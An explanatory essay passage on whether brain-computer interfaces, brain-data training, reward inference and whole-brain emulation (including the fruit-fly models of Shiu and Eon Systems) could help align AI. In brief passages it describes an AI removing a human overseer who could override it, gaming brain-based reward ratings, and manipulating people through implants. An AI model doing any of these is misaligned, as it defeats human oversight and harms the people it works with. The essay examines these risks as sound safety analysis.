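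A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. To estimate the rate for typing, you multiply the number of characters per second by the average information in each. Someone who types 120 words a minute produces about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the total is about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder adds no information, because the text stays the same. The figure for speech is higher partly because it is adjusted less for how well listeners can predict what comes next.

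Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, collected the best rates that researchers had reported for brain-computer interfaces. Some of them are below, with the two estimates for people without an interface:

| Method | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| No interface | Speaking | 39 |
| No interface | Typical behaviour | about 10 |
| Electrodes in the brain | Speech | 8.7 and 13.3 (two studies) |
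| Electrodes in the brain | Moving a cursor | 8.0 |
| Electrodes in the brain | Handwriting | 6.6 |
| Brain scanner (fMRI) | Text | 7.0 |
| Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) | Spelling | 1.3 |
| Ultrasound | Intended movements | 0.09 |

These rates come from very different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Researchers achieved the highest rate in the survey, 16.9, with scalp electrodes while people looked at flickering targets. By 2024, the best interfaces roughly matched the rate of ordinary behaviour but were slower than talking. They offered a lot to people who couldn't speak or type, but no gain in speed to people who could.

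Better hardware will probably raise these rates, but it can raise them a thousandfold only if people form intentions far faster than they can speak or type them. If intentions form slowly, most of the capacity added by more electrodes would go unused.

Jiang thinks much of the limit is inside the brain, and uses a Rubik's cube to explain how behaviour can be so rich when the rate is so low. A skilled solver makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn also requires precise finger control and constant correction by touch and sight, but practised movements and the cube's mechanism handle that control. An implant could carry out a decision faster, but it would do much less to speed up the next one.

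The body may even have set the speed at which the brain works. Over evolution, mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume, while brain rhythms kept similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles are part of the reason. Muscle proteins differ little between mammals, so commands have to reach the muscles within similar times whether the brain is large or small. This is speculative, but if it is right, embodied cognition counts against Musk's plan, because a brain that evolved to drive muscles would have had no use for forming intentions a thousand times faster than muscles could act on them.

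Musk can reasonably reply that Zheng and Meister measured what people do, so their estimate can't rule out plans or meanings that pass through the brain faster than anyone can express them. Jiang accepts that nobody knows how much might go unexpressed in this way. An implant could also pick up things that never reach behaviour, such as fatigue, passing emotions and words that a person considers but doesn't say.

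In 2025, Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The system also picked up some numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to say the numbers in their heads. To protect users' privacy, the researchers tested a version that ignored inner speech until the user thought of a password.

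More information of this kind would not necessarily tie AI more closely to human will. People often have impulses they decide not to act on. Someone who briefly wants to ruin a rude colleague's career does not want a machine to act on that wish. The person therefore has to select which thoughts count as instructions, and Jiang argues that this selection is slow. An AI with a fast link to a person's brain could learn far more about the person than they could ever say, without receiving their decisions much faster.

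### Whether a faster link would keep AI under control

Control may depend very little on the speed of the link, since an order to stop takes only one bit. A machine whose goal is to do what people want can follow orders over a slow connection and fill in the gaps sensibly, as a good assistant does with a short email. Faster orders give a machine with other goals no more reason to obey. The link gives it information about what people want, but it can have that information without caring about them, as a con artist does.

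niplav makes a similar objection, which is that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and check its plans. An implant might make the person twice as fast, but that advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Even a much larger gain might not last long. Suppose that an implant made people ten times better at supervising AI, and that supervision became harder as quickly as METR's time horizons are growing, doubling every 3.6 months. The gain would be gone in a year.

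Better versions of the proposal do more than send instructions faster. niplav suggests that people with implants could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice undesirable plans early. Implants might also improve people's own thinking, for example by letting them hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, or pass a complicated idea to someone else without explaining it. But researchers who want to make AI more powerful could use the same implants, so it is unclear whether safety would gain more than capability.

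A person's brain activity could also form part of an AI's reward signal. The AI would present possible outcomes, an implant would register how desirable the person found each one, and the AI would pursue those rated highest. This is closer to value transfer, because rewards shape what an AI learns to pursue. It could also draw on preferences that people find hard to put into words.

However, the AI would be learning to get high ratings, which it might get by making a bad outcome look good to the rater. niplav adds that the brain probably doesn't store final values in a form that an AI could read separately from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. As with Miller's donuts, someone would still have to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences the AI should serve.

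Joining AI to a human brain would best preserve human motives if the person did the long-term planning and the AI carried out only the short steps, with no long-term aims of its own. The motives would then stay in the person and not be transferred to the AI. People already use AI in much this way, and a faster link between brain and AI could let them keep doing so for longer.

Once machines planned better than people, the human in this arrangement would be the slowest part of the system, and a company that removed the human might outcompete one that didn't. If the AI had aims of its own, it would also have a reason to remove the human, who could override it. The arrangement therefore works best if the AI is already safe or if governments stop companies from building faster systems without the human.

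"Merging" is hard to assess because it could refer to any of these arrangements. niplav looked for a public explanation of how merging would make AI go well and couldn't find one, which seemed worrying because a company had been founded on the idea. Musk could answer that inventors often start before they have a complete theory, and that the implants are worth developing for paralysed people anyway. That is a good reason to build them, but it isn't a plan for making AI safe. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued research on brain-computer interfaces about one and a half times as highly as before, but still preferred other approaches to alignment.

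### Influence in the other direction

A link fast enough to make the AI feel like part of the self would also have to send signals into the brain, and such signals can change what people want. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes deep in the brain, and the stimulation occasionally makes patients manic or impulsive. This is some evidence that a machine can alter a person's motives through an implant, but there is much less evidence that the person's motives can be transferred to the machine.

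niplav warns that an unaligned AI with this kind of access might take control of the person. People have had a long time to develop defences against manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it. They have had no comparable practice in resisting electrical signals inside their own heads.

This problem would be worse if the AI felt like "you", as Musk hopes it will. People who get bad advice from a chatbot can tell that it came from outside them. If the same suggestion felt like their own idea, they would be less likely to question it. They might change until they agreed completely with the AI.

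A defender can point out that a link that only reads from the brain avoids most of this danger, and Neuralink's current trials use the implant to read. But such a link would join the AI and the brain in only one direction, since the AI's thoughts would still reach the person through a screen or loudspeaker. It would also help an unaligned AI learn more about human psychology, which it could use to manipulate people by ordinary means.

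Another way to join brains and machines is to build machines with living neurons. Some researchers hope to compute with brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues used a simpler system, a flat layer of human or mouse neurons in a dish. They reported that the neurons got better at the video game Pong when hits were followed by regular electrical signals and misses by unpredictable ones. Living neurons could also connect a brain to a machine. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body lie on the surface of the cortex and grow into it. A camera or electrodes read the neurons' activity, and light stimulates them. None of this makes a machine more likely to share human values, because psychopaths have human neurons too, and tissue in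 a dish has not grown up among people or had a body to look after.

### Training AI on brain recordings

AI could also learn from recordings of people's brains, without a permanent connection to anyone. Mineault and colleagues' roadmap assesses several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose, in this case brain recordings.

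Proponents hope that brain activity contains information about how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. Two people may both refuse a bribe, one because it is wrong and the other for fear of getting caught. A model that learns only from their answers can't tell them apart, and it might copy the second person, who would take the bribe if nobody were looking. A brain recording might reveal the difference. The roadmap suggests that recordings could be most useful where people struggle to explain themselves, as in moral judgement or social intuition.

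Researchers play the same story to a person in a scanner and to a model, then adjust the model so that its internal activity better predicts the person's brain activity. Moussa and colleagues did this with three families of speech models. The models became better at tasks that depend on meaning, such as recognising speech and identifying sentence types, and relied less on superficial features of the sound.

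Results on morality have been less encouraging. Mineault and colleagues cite one attempt to fine-tune language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, but the training produced no benefit. The attempt may have used too little data, so it doesn't show that the method can't work. But by the end of 2024, nobody had clearly demonstrated a gain from brain data on anything directly relevant to AI safety.

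Brain data is also much more expensive to collect than data on what people say and do. A volunteer typing at home produces about 10 bits per second, while one in a scanner produces about 7 and needs a special room, a technician and a very expensive magnet. Because the recordings are noisy, researchers need many hours from each person. In one project, researchers scanned people while they watched six seasons of the television series *Friends*, about 50 hours in all, and early results suggested modest gains for models that process sound.

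A later result strengthens the case for using data on people's choices, which is cheaper to collect than brain recordings. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Its internal activity also became more similar to human brain activity, although the researchers had not trained it on any brain recordings. Data on choices may therefore be enough for many purposes. Recordings would still be useful for studying motives that people hide or don't know they have, which may be the most important ones for safety.

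### Embodied digital twins

A more ambitious proposal in the roadmap is the embodied digital twin, a model of an animal's brain activity, body and surroundings together. A copy of a nervous system starts from its wiring, but a twin starts from recordings of what the animal and its neurons do. Researchers would build one in stages:

1. They record an animal's neural activity and movements as it behaves naturally.
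2. They train a model to predict the next moment from the moments before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.
3. They give the model a simulated body in a simulated world, so that its movements change what it senses.
4. They train it further there, to cover situations missing from the recordings.

Parts of this approach already work in animals. Aldarondo and colleagues trained a neural network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats had moved. The network's activity came to resemble activity in the brain regions that control movement in real rats, although the researchers had trained it only to imitate the movements.

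A twin of a kind person would predict kind behaviour, and since its predictions control its body, it would also behave kindly. As long as the predictions were good, the gap between knowing and caring might not matter much. But the predictions would be least reliable in situations unlike the recordings, such as gaining control of a thousand copies of oneself. Small errors can also build up, as they do in weather forecasts, so the roadmap suggests judging twins partly on whether they behave in typical ways over long periods.

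Mineault and colleagues think twins might be safer than ordinary AI because brain data and a body would rule out many of the stranger ways to be intelligent. They say this premise needs careful examination, and Yoshida and Man's experiments show why. The simulated agents had bodies to keep alive, but they let their partners starve unless the designers had coupled the agents.

### How slowly recording is improving

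Progress on all of these methods depends on how much of the brain researchers can record. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons scientists can record at once with electrodes has doubled about every 5.2 years since 1990. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would double 17 times in 5.2 years. The two trends track different things, but if powerful AI arrives soon, the recordings will probably not be ready in time to help with it.

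If the trend continues, recordings of 10,000 neurons will be common by 2035. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and at the same rate it would take roughly another 120 years to record them all. Imaging methods that make active neurons light up are improving faster. The number of neurons they can record doubles about every 1.6 years and could reach 10 million by 2035. But scientists use these methods mainly in animals, because they usually have to alter the neurons genetically first.

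Researchers may not need to record every neuron, because neurons tend to act together. In zebrafish larvae, a few hundred underlying patterns captured the activity that Mineault and colleagues could reliably measure. This is less than 0.1% of the number of neurons. Estimates for mice range from about 10,000 patterns to a million. These numbers rise as scientists record more neurons and richer behaviour, so the figure for a person living an ordinary life could be very large.

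### Inferring what the brain rewards

The other methods mostly give a model information about people. Inferring the brain's reward functions is an attempt to find out what motivates people, so that engineers could build some of the same motives into a machine. A reward function assigns a value to each outcome, and a learning system adjusts its behavior based on those values.

One way to look for it starts from dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release. These neurons fire more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. This matches a quantity in reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

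δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the future reward the animal expected beforehand, V(s′) is the future reward it expects afterwards, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If scientists could measure δ and the two expectations, they could solve for r. For example, if an animal expected 3 units of reward, expects nothing further and δ is +2, the reward was 5.

Real brains are harder to work with because dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and their activity depends on the animal's internal state. Rewards also have many components, including food, sleep, affection and caring for the young. They change over a lifetime, and many shrink as a need is met.

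The other main method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. However, many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the method usually assumes that people are good at getting what they want. Under that assumption, someone who keeps smoking while trying to quit might seem to want to smoke more than anything else. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining behavioural data with brain recordings to narrow down the possible rewards.

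A third approach trains networks on different goals to see which ends up most like the brain, but so far it has not distinguished well between goals. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to podcasts, even though the listeners spoke only English. On several standard tests, the similarity between vision models and the brain had barely improved in six years.

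Songbirds are the clearest example of how an acquired value can work in a brain. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire more when its song sounds better than expected by the tutor's standard, and less when it sounds worse. The bird learned this standard from another bird but pursues it using an ancient reward system. People may acquire some cultural values in a similar way, which would help explain how acquired preferences can become as durable as inherent ones.

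Steven Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited circuits that steer the learning by supplying drives and rewards. To make AI safer, Byrnes wants scientists to work out the circuits behind human social and moral instincts, edit them, and install something similar in AI. This proposal allows for Yudkowsky's point about fur, because it would supply the inherited circuits as well as the experience.

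The main difficulty with this approach is that scientists know least about the drives it most depends on. They understand the reward pathways for food fairly well, partly because obesity drugs target them. The roadmap lists affection, parental care and other social instincts among the poorly understood drives.

### Copying human flaws

A successful transfer could also give a powerful machine motives that nobody wants it to have. Mineault and colleagues warn that naively copying the human brain's design would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths. People go to war, favour their own families and groups, and are easy to manipulate. Even copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would raise hard questions about identity and values, and the copy might turn out differently in different circumstances, as identical twins often do.

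The roadmap therefore recommends copying selected features, such as the ability to cooperate and to understand other minds, and leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. This is sensible, but designers would have to decide which human motives were good, and they couldn't determine that from a brain recording. The good motives may also be hard to separate from the bad. The same drive may make a mother sit up all night with a sick child and later get him a job he doesn't deserve, so an engineer who removed the favouritism might also remove some of the devotion.

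## The emulated fruit fly: what copying a brain has preserved so far

Engineers who copied a whole nervous system would not have to choose which motives to transfer, because a faithful copy would include all of them. Nobody has done this for a person or any other mammal. The largest brain mapped completely so far is the fruit fly's, which has about 139,000 neurons. Flies look for food, court, fight and avoid bitter tastes, so copying a fly's brain could show whether simple motives survive.

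### From a brain to a program

Turning a fly's brain into software takes four main steps:

1. Researchers stain a dead fly's brain with heavy metals, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope.
2. Software follows each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes.
3. Software finds the synapses, where one neuron signals to another, and predicts which chemical each neuron releases. The chemical indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.
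4. Researchers give every neuron a simple rule for when to fire. They then activate some of the neurons and see what the others do.

In 2024, the FlyWire project published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, from a female. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that correcting it took 33 person-years of human work. Correcting one neuron took 19 minutes on average, whereas reconstructing one in 2018 took about 11 hours.

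The best-known program built from this map is the one that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested against living flies. Its firing rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire, treats a neuron as a leaky bucket that empties itself whenever it fills up:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and T, about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. The input from other neurons is g. Each time a connected neuron fires, g jumps up if that neuron is excitatory or drops if it is inhibitory, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between the two. This change then fades. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and v returns to −52 mV.

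For example, a steady input of 10 mV pushes the voltage towards −42 mV, so the neuron reaches its threshold after about 24 milliseconds and fires. With a steady input of 5 mV, the voltage levels off at −47 mV and the neuron never fires.

Real neurons differ greatly in shape and chemistry, but all 127,400 neurons in the model follow this rule with the same constants. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. They chose it so that a strong sugar signal would produce a realistic response in MN9, a neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with.

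### What the 91% measures

When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation, but it fired in only 1 of 100 after they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. So the response depends on how a fly's brain is wired.

Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to slightly salty food. The model instead predicted that these neurons discourage feeding, although not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then tested both predictions in flies bred so that light would switch those neurons on, and both were right.

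The researchers could check 164 predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. Most of these predictions were about whether activating a particular type of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. The figure does not mean that a simulated fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time.

It also somewhat overstates how well the model did. In the largest experiment, which covered 106 types of neuron, the model was right about 101. But only 14 types made real flies extend the proboscis, so a program that answered "no" every time would have been right about 92, or 87%. Unlike that program, the model found 10 of the 14, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

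### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". He expects a good upload of a person to keep that person's values and moral intuitions, though whether such a person would be safe is a separate question.

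The 91% matches the figure that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues published in 2024 for a brain model with no body. In published reviews of *The digital sphinx*, a critical response to the video, peer reviewers point out that Eon released no paper, preprint or code with its claims, so there is no comparable figure for the fly with a body.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious than the announcement. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and a few of its output neurons send commands to the body. The body then moves, which changes what the fly senses.

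| Behaviour | What the brain model did | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Output neurons set the forward speed | Controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs |
| Steering | Output neurons signalled a turn | Eon's engineers chose how sharply a given signal would turn the body |
| Grooming | Touch signals from "dusty" antennae reached the neurons that command grooming | Controllers moved the forelegs |
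| Feeding | Taste signals reached MN9 | The body model turned MN9's activity into eating |

The brain model therefore helped choose among a few behaviours that the body model was already built to perform. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon did not simulate these neurons, and it used only a handful of the more than 1,000 that carry commands down from the brain. It calls the visual system's activity in the video "decorative" because that activity had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

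*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a three-line script could have replaced the connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would have looked much the same, so it can't show whether the brain model was doing anything a real fly's brain does. Supporters of brain emulation were also critical, and Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warned against "Science by Press Release".

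### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers at the University of Washington posted a preprint about a virtual animal with a worm's connectome and a fly's body, which they had been working on since December. The published version, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), describes how they randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The virtual animal walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and its connectome had only 302 neurons.

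Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction between simulation and emulation explains what went wrong. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a brain emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

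A copied person's values raise the same problem. A copy could behave well in every test without having the original person's motives, just as someone can refuse a bribe only because they fear getting caught.

The sphinx is only a partial parallel to Eon's fly. Its trained network had to learn to move the legs from the worm's activity, while Eon mostly used a few neurons to trigger ready-made controllers. The reviewers also noted that Brunton and colleagues had not tried a random network in place of the worm's. Worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking.

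In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggests that any random network might make Eon's fly walk. That seems plausible, since the controllers produce most of the walking. Feeding is probably different, because shuffling the connections in Shiu's model nearly always stopped MN9 from responding to sugar. Eon could find out by shuffling its own fly's wiring and seeing which behaviours disappeared. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

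### The male fly

A newer map includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) first described the whole central nervous system of a male fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and the journal *Cell* published the finished work in September 2026. The map covers about 166,700 neurons across the brain, the nerve cord and the neck that joins them. Imaging took seven microscopes 13 months, and correcting the map took 44 person-years. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

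The map lets researchers trace a signal from the eyes to the legs without guessing how the brain's commands reach the muscles. It is complete in that it includes essentially every neuron that could be traced, but only 40% of the detected connections have both ends attached to a corrected neuron. Many of the rest end on small fragments that nobody has assigned to a neuron.

Members of the public soon used the map to make virtual flies that seemed to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault, also the lead author of the roadmap on neuroscience and AI safety, found that most of these flies did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single song and couldn't play others. In several projects, a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the connectome was irrelevant.

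We can learn more about motivation by comparing the sexes. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, just under 5% of the neurons in the male's brain are specific to males or differ in form from the female's, and 12% show some difference in wiring. The sensory and motor neurons are largely the same in both sexes. The differences are concentrated in regions that help the fly choose what to do, where they direct the same sensory information into circuits for different behaviours.

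Berg and colleagues mention that virgin female mice care for pups while virgin males kill them, and that a group of neurons that differs between the sexes controls both responses. This is good evidence that wiring can hold part of a motive, even one as close to human concerns as protecting the young. A sufficiently good map would presumably preserve that part.

### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes or how long the signal takes. It also leaves out how connections strengthen and weaken with experience. Eon's fly has fixed connections, so it can't form long-term memories. A copied person with the same limitation might keep their old values but couldn't learn to care about anyone new.

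Shiu's model also omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond, sometimes across large parts of the brain. In the model, a neuron that releases dopamine simply excites the neurons it connects to, as most other neurons do.

Some neurons work mainly through neuropeptides, small proteins that can travel beyond the synapse. One type of fly neuron, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in living flies, but the model predicted that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for extending the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues suspected the mismatch came from a neuropeptide missing from the model. When they reduced the activity of a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those neurons, flies behaved as if the neurons had been silenced.

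The nematode worm *C. elegans* shows how much difference these omissions can make. It has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986, yet simulations of it still reproduce only basic behaviours such as crawling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in living worms and measured signals between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses.

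### Why hunger isn't in the map

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, while a fly that has just eaten may ignore the same sugar. The wiring can be identical in both cases. Hunger mainly changes how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons after them respond.

The firing rule shows how this could work. Suppose that when the fly is hungry, sugar provides a steady input of 10 mV to a neuron involved in feeding, and that a meal halves the response of the sugar-sensing neurons, so the input falls to 5 mV. In the earlier example, the neuron fired at 10 mV but never at 5 mV. The fly would stop feeding although none of its connections had changed.

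Shiu's model can predict what a fly's brain will do once sugar has become attractive. But the model has no hunger, so the researchers have to decide how attractive the sugar is by setting how strongly the sugar neurons fire. At 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons in the model responded, and at 200 spikes a second, 455 did.

Eon Systems says that hunger, fullness, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing from its virtual fly. That is a serious gap if the purpose of copying a brain is to copy its values. The fly's body has sensors and limbs but no energy level to restore. It goes to the banana because taste signals steer it there, and eating doesn't satisfy any need.

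Such omissions probably damage motives more than skills. The path from an itchy antenna to a grooming movement can work much the same way all day, so a fixed map captures it fairly well. Motives have to change with an animal's condition, and much of that change is chemical. In people, stress, tiredness and the hormones of late pregnancy all affect what a person cares about. A map of a mother's brain might include every route from the sound of her baby's cry to the muscles that lift the baby, but omit the chemical state that makes the cry so hard to ignore.

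Biologists know roughly where hunger acts in a fly, so Eon could add hunger to its fly by simulating an energy level that adjusts the sugar neurons. But engineers would have designed that hunger, just as Yoshida and Man had to choose how much weight one simulated agent would give to another's hunger. To do the same for a person, engineers would need a list of all the states that matter and where each one acts, which nobody has. Microscopy that labels particular molecules as well as showing the wiring may eventually provide some of that list.

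### The distance to a human brain

The table compares the fly's brain with a human one. The human synapse figure is a common rough estimate, and the data figures assume images with a resolution of 10 nanometres.

| | Fruit fly's brain | Human brain | Human brain is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,255 | about 86 billion | about 600,000 times |
| Synapses | over 50 million | roughly 100 trillion | about 2 million times |
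| Raw image data | about 80 terabytes | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | 25 to 35 million times |

A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a much smaller total for a human brain, about 0.2 zettabytes, because it assumes coarser images and half as much data per point. Hard disks to store that much data would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices. At the same prices, storing the larger estimate without compression would cost $22 billion to $31 billion, which a large company or a government could afford.

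Tracing the neurons would cost far more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per finished neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's. Mineault and colleagues estimated in 2024 that mapping a human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. Imaging it within ten years would take about 50,000 microscopes.

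These costs could fall quickly, because most of the money would pay people to correct the software's mistakes. Mineault and colleagues extrapolated from a plan for a mouse brain in which corrections took up more than 97% of the budget. If the same proportions held for a human brain and AI did all the corrections, the cost would drop to between $0.6 trillion and $1.8 trillion. The latest AI methods have already cut some of the most important tracing errors by at least 90%.

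The largest piece of human brain that scientists have imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and by late 2025 people had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 neurons.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A single graphics chip can run a model of an insect's entire nervous system. Large clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and wiring that wasn't copied from any person.

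The hardest part may be finding out what the neurons do. Scientists can take as long as they need to image a dead brain, but they have to record neural activity while the animal is alive, and they have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's individual neurons at once. In a worm, they have recorded about half. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect full recordings of mammal brains in the foreseeable future, so emulating a human brain would require inferring how its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They recommend learning to make these inferences in worms, fish and flies first, where researchers can check them against living animals. To check whether an emulation captures hunger, researchers would have to test the same virtual fly before and after a meal.

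## Emulated humans as a source of aligned AI

If engineers overcame these obstacles and could run a faithful copy of a kind and honest person's brain, the copy would start out kind and honest too. Nobody would have to describe those values or work out how to build them in.

### Why a copy would start with a person's values

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) suggests that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, an idea that most later work on uploading builds on. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. Just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read if he gets every letter right, engineers could copy a person's honesty without knowing how the brain produces it.

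Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce a mind of some kind, from a person emulation, which reproduces a particular mind. The argument about values depends on person emulation, since a generic human mind could have almost any character. Because brains are noisy, the copy doesn't have to do exactly what the original would have done, only something the original might have done. The copy of an honest accountant should still be honest, even if it makes different small choices.

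The nonprofit Foresight Institute has tried to turn emulation into a safety strategy. In 2023 it invited thirty researchers to a workshop near Oxford. The resulting report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2023), describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Emulated people could then supervise other AI systems or work on the alignment problem themselves. According to the report, the strategy can work only if powerful AI does not arrive too soon, a concerted effort can speed emulation up a lot, and that effort does not create new dangers. At a second workshop, in Berkeley, one working group described emulations as "aligned by default", according to *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024).

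*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong post, offers what its author calls an existence proof that a more intelligent agent could be reliably aligned with a less intelligent one, which people often doubt. A fast copy of you would be more capable than you are, and it would presumably still want to protect your family and friends. The author's weak claim is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. The strong claim is that an emulation could be almost perfectly aligned with its original, which the author thinks is roughly true of some people and false of others.

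Both claims rest mostly on the author's expectation of how they would behave as an emulation, and people are not very good at predicting their own behavior even in much more ordinary situations. The author also admits that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original. Still, the basic point is a good one, because an ordinary AI has to acquire human values somehow, while a faithful copy of a person would already have them and would only need to keep them.

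### Imitating a person without a scan

The same post proposes a way to get an emulation without a brain scanner. An AI that served one person across many kinds of tasks would need an increasingly detailed model of that person. The model could omit some details, such as how the person bends a wrist when flossing, but the author suspects that it would eventually contain more or less the whole mind, so that aligning an AI with someone would amount to uploading them slowly and indirectly.

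The author goes further and suggests that nothing short of an emulation may work. This is doubtful, because parents and friends look after people whose minds they have not copied. The author replies that parents shape their children's values to suit their own, and that close friends simulate each other in some detail. But a good nurse can care for a stranger from the first day by asking questions. Someone who cares about another person has a reason to find out what that person wants, and doesn't need to know everything beforehand.

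The practical proposal has four steps:

1. Record a person's brain activity and other bodily signals along with everything the person does.
2. Train a new neural network to predict the person's next action from the recordings.
3. Gradually give the network older brain data, so that it has to work out what the brain did in the meantime.
4. Run the network without the person.

The brain data are meant to address an objection from Yudkowsky. An actress who could predict everything you were about to do would have to be cleverer than you, and she might have aims of her own. A network trained to predict a person could be like her, because predicting a choice is harder than making one. Suppose someone picks tea or coffee depending on which memory comes to mind. Running a simulation of that person once produces a choice. To predict the choice, a network must estimate how likely each drink is, perhaps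 by running the simulation a thousand times and counting the results. Ten such choices in a row have 1,024 possible outcomes, so the extra work grows quickly.

If the recordings reveal which memory came to mind, the network has almost nothing left to estimate. Predicting the person then takes no more intelligence than simulating them, so training is less likely to produce a clever system that only acts like the person. Step 3 is necessary because very recent brain data might show a decision the person had already made, and the network could then copy that decision without learning anything about how the person decides.

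The author considers the outside world the biggest obstacle. If a phone rings and the recordings leave out the sound, the network can predict what the person does next only by predicting phone calls, so it would have to learn about much more than one human being. The person would therefore have to be recorded in a carefully controlled place where the data captured everything that reached them.

The author also warns strongly against starting from a large existing model, because it might already be far more capable than the person. Even with these precautions, a network can reproduce behaviour through the wrong internal causes, as when the virtual fly walked using a worm's connectome. The author accepts that imitation by very large networks isn't safe by default. Imitation has to infer the causes of a person's behaviour, whereas a scan at least starts from them.

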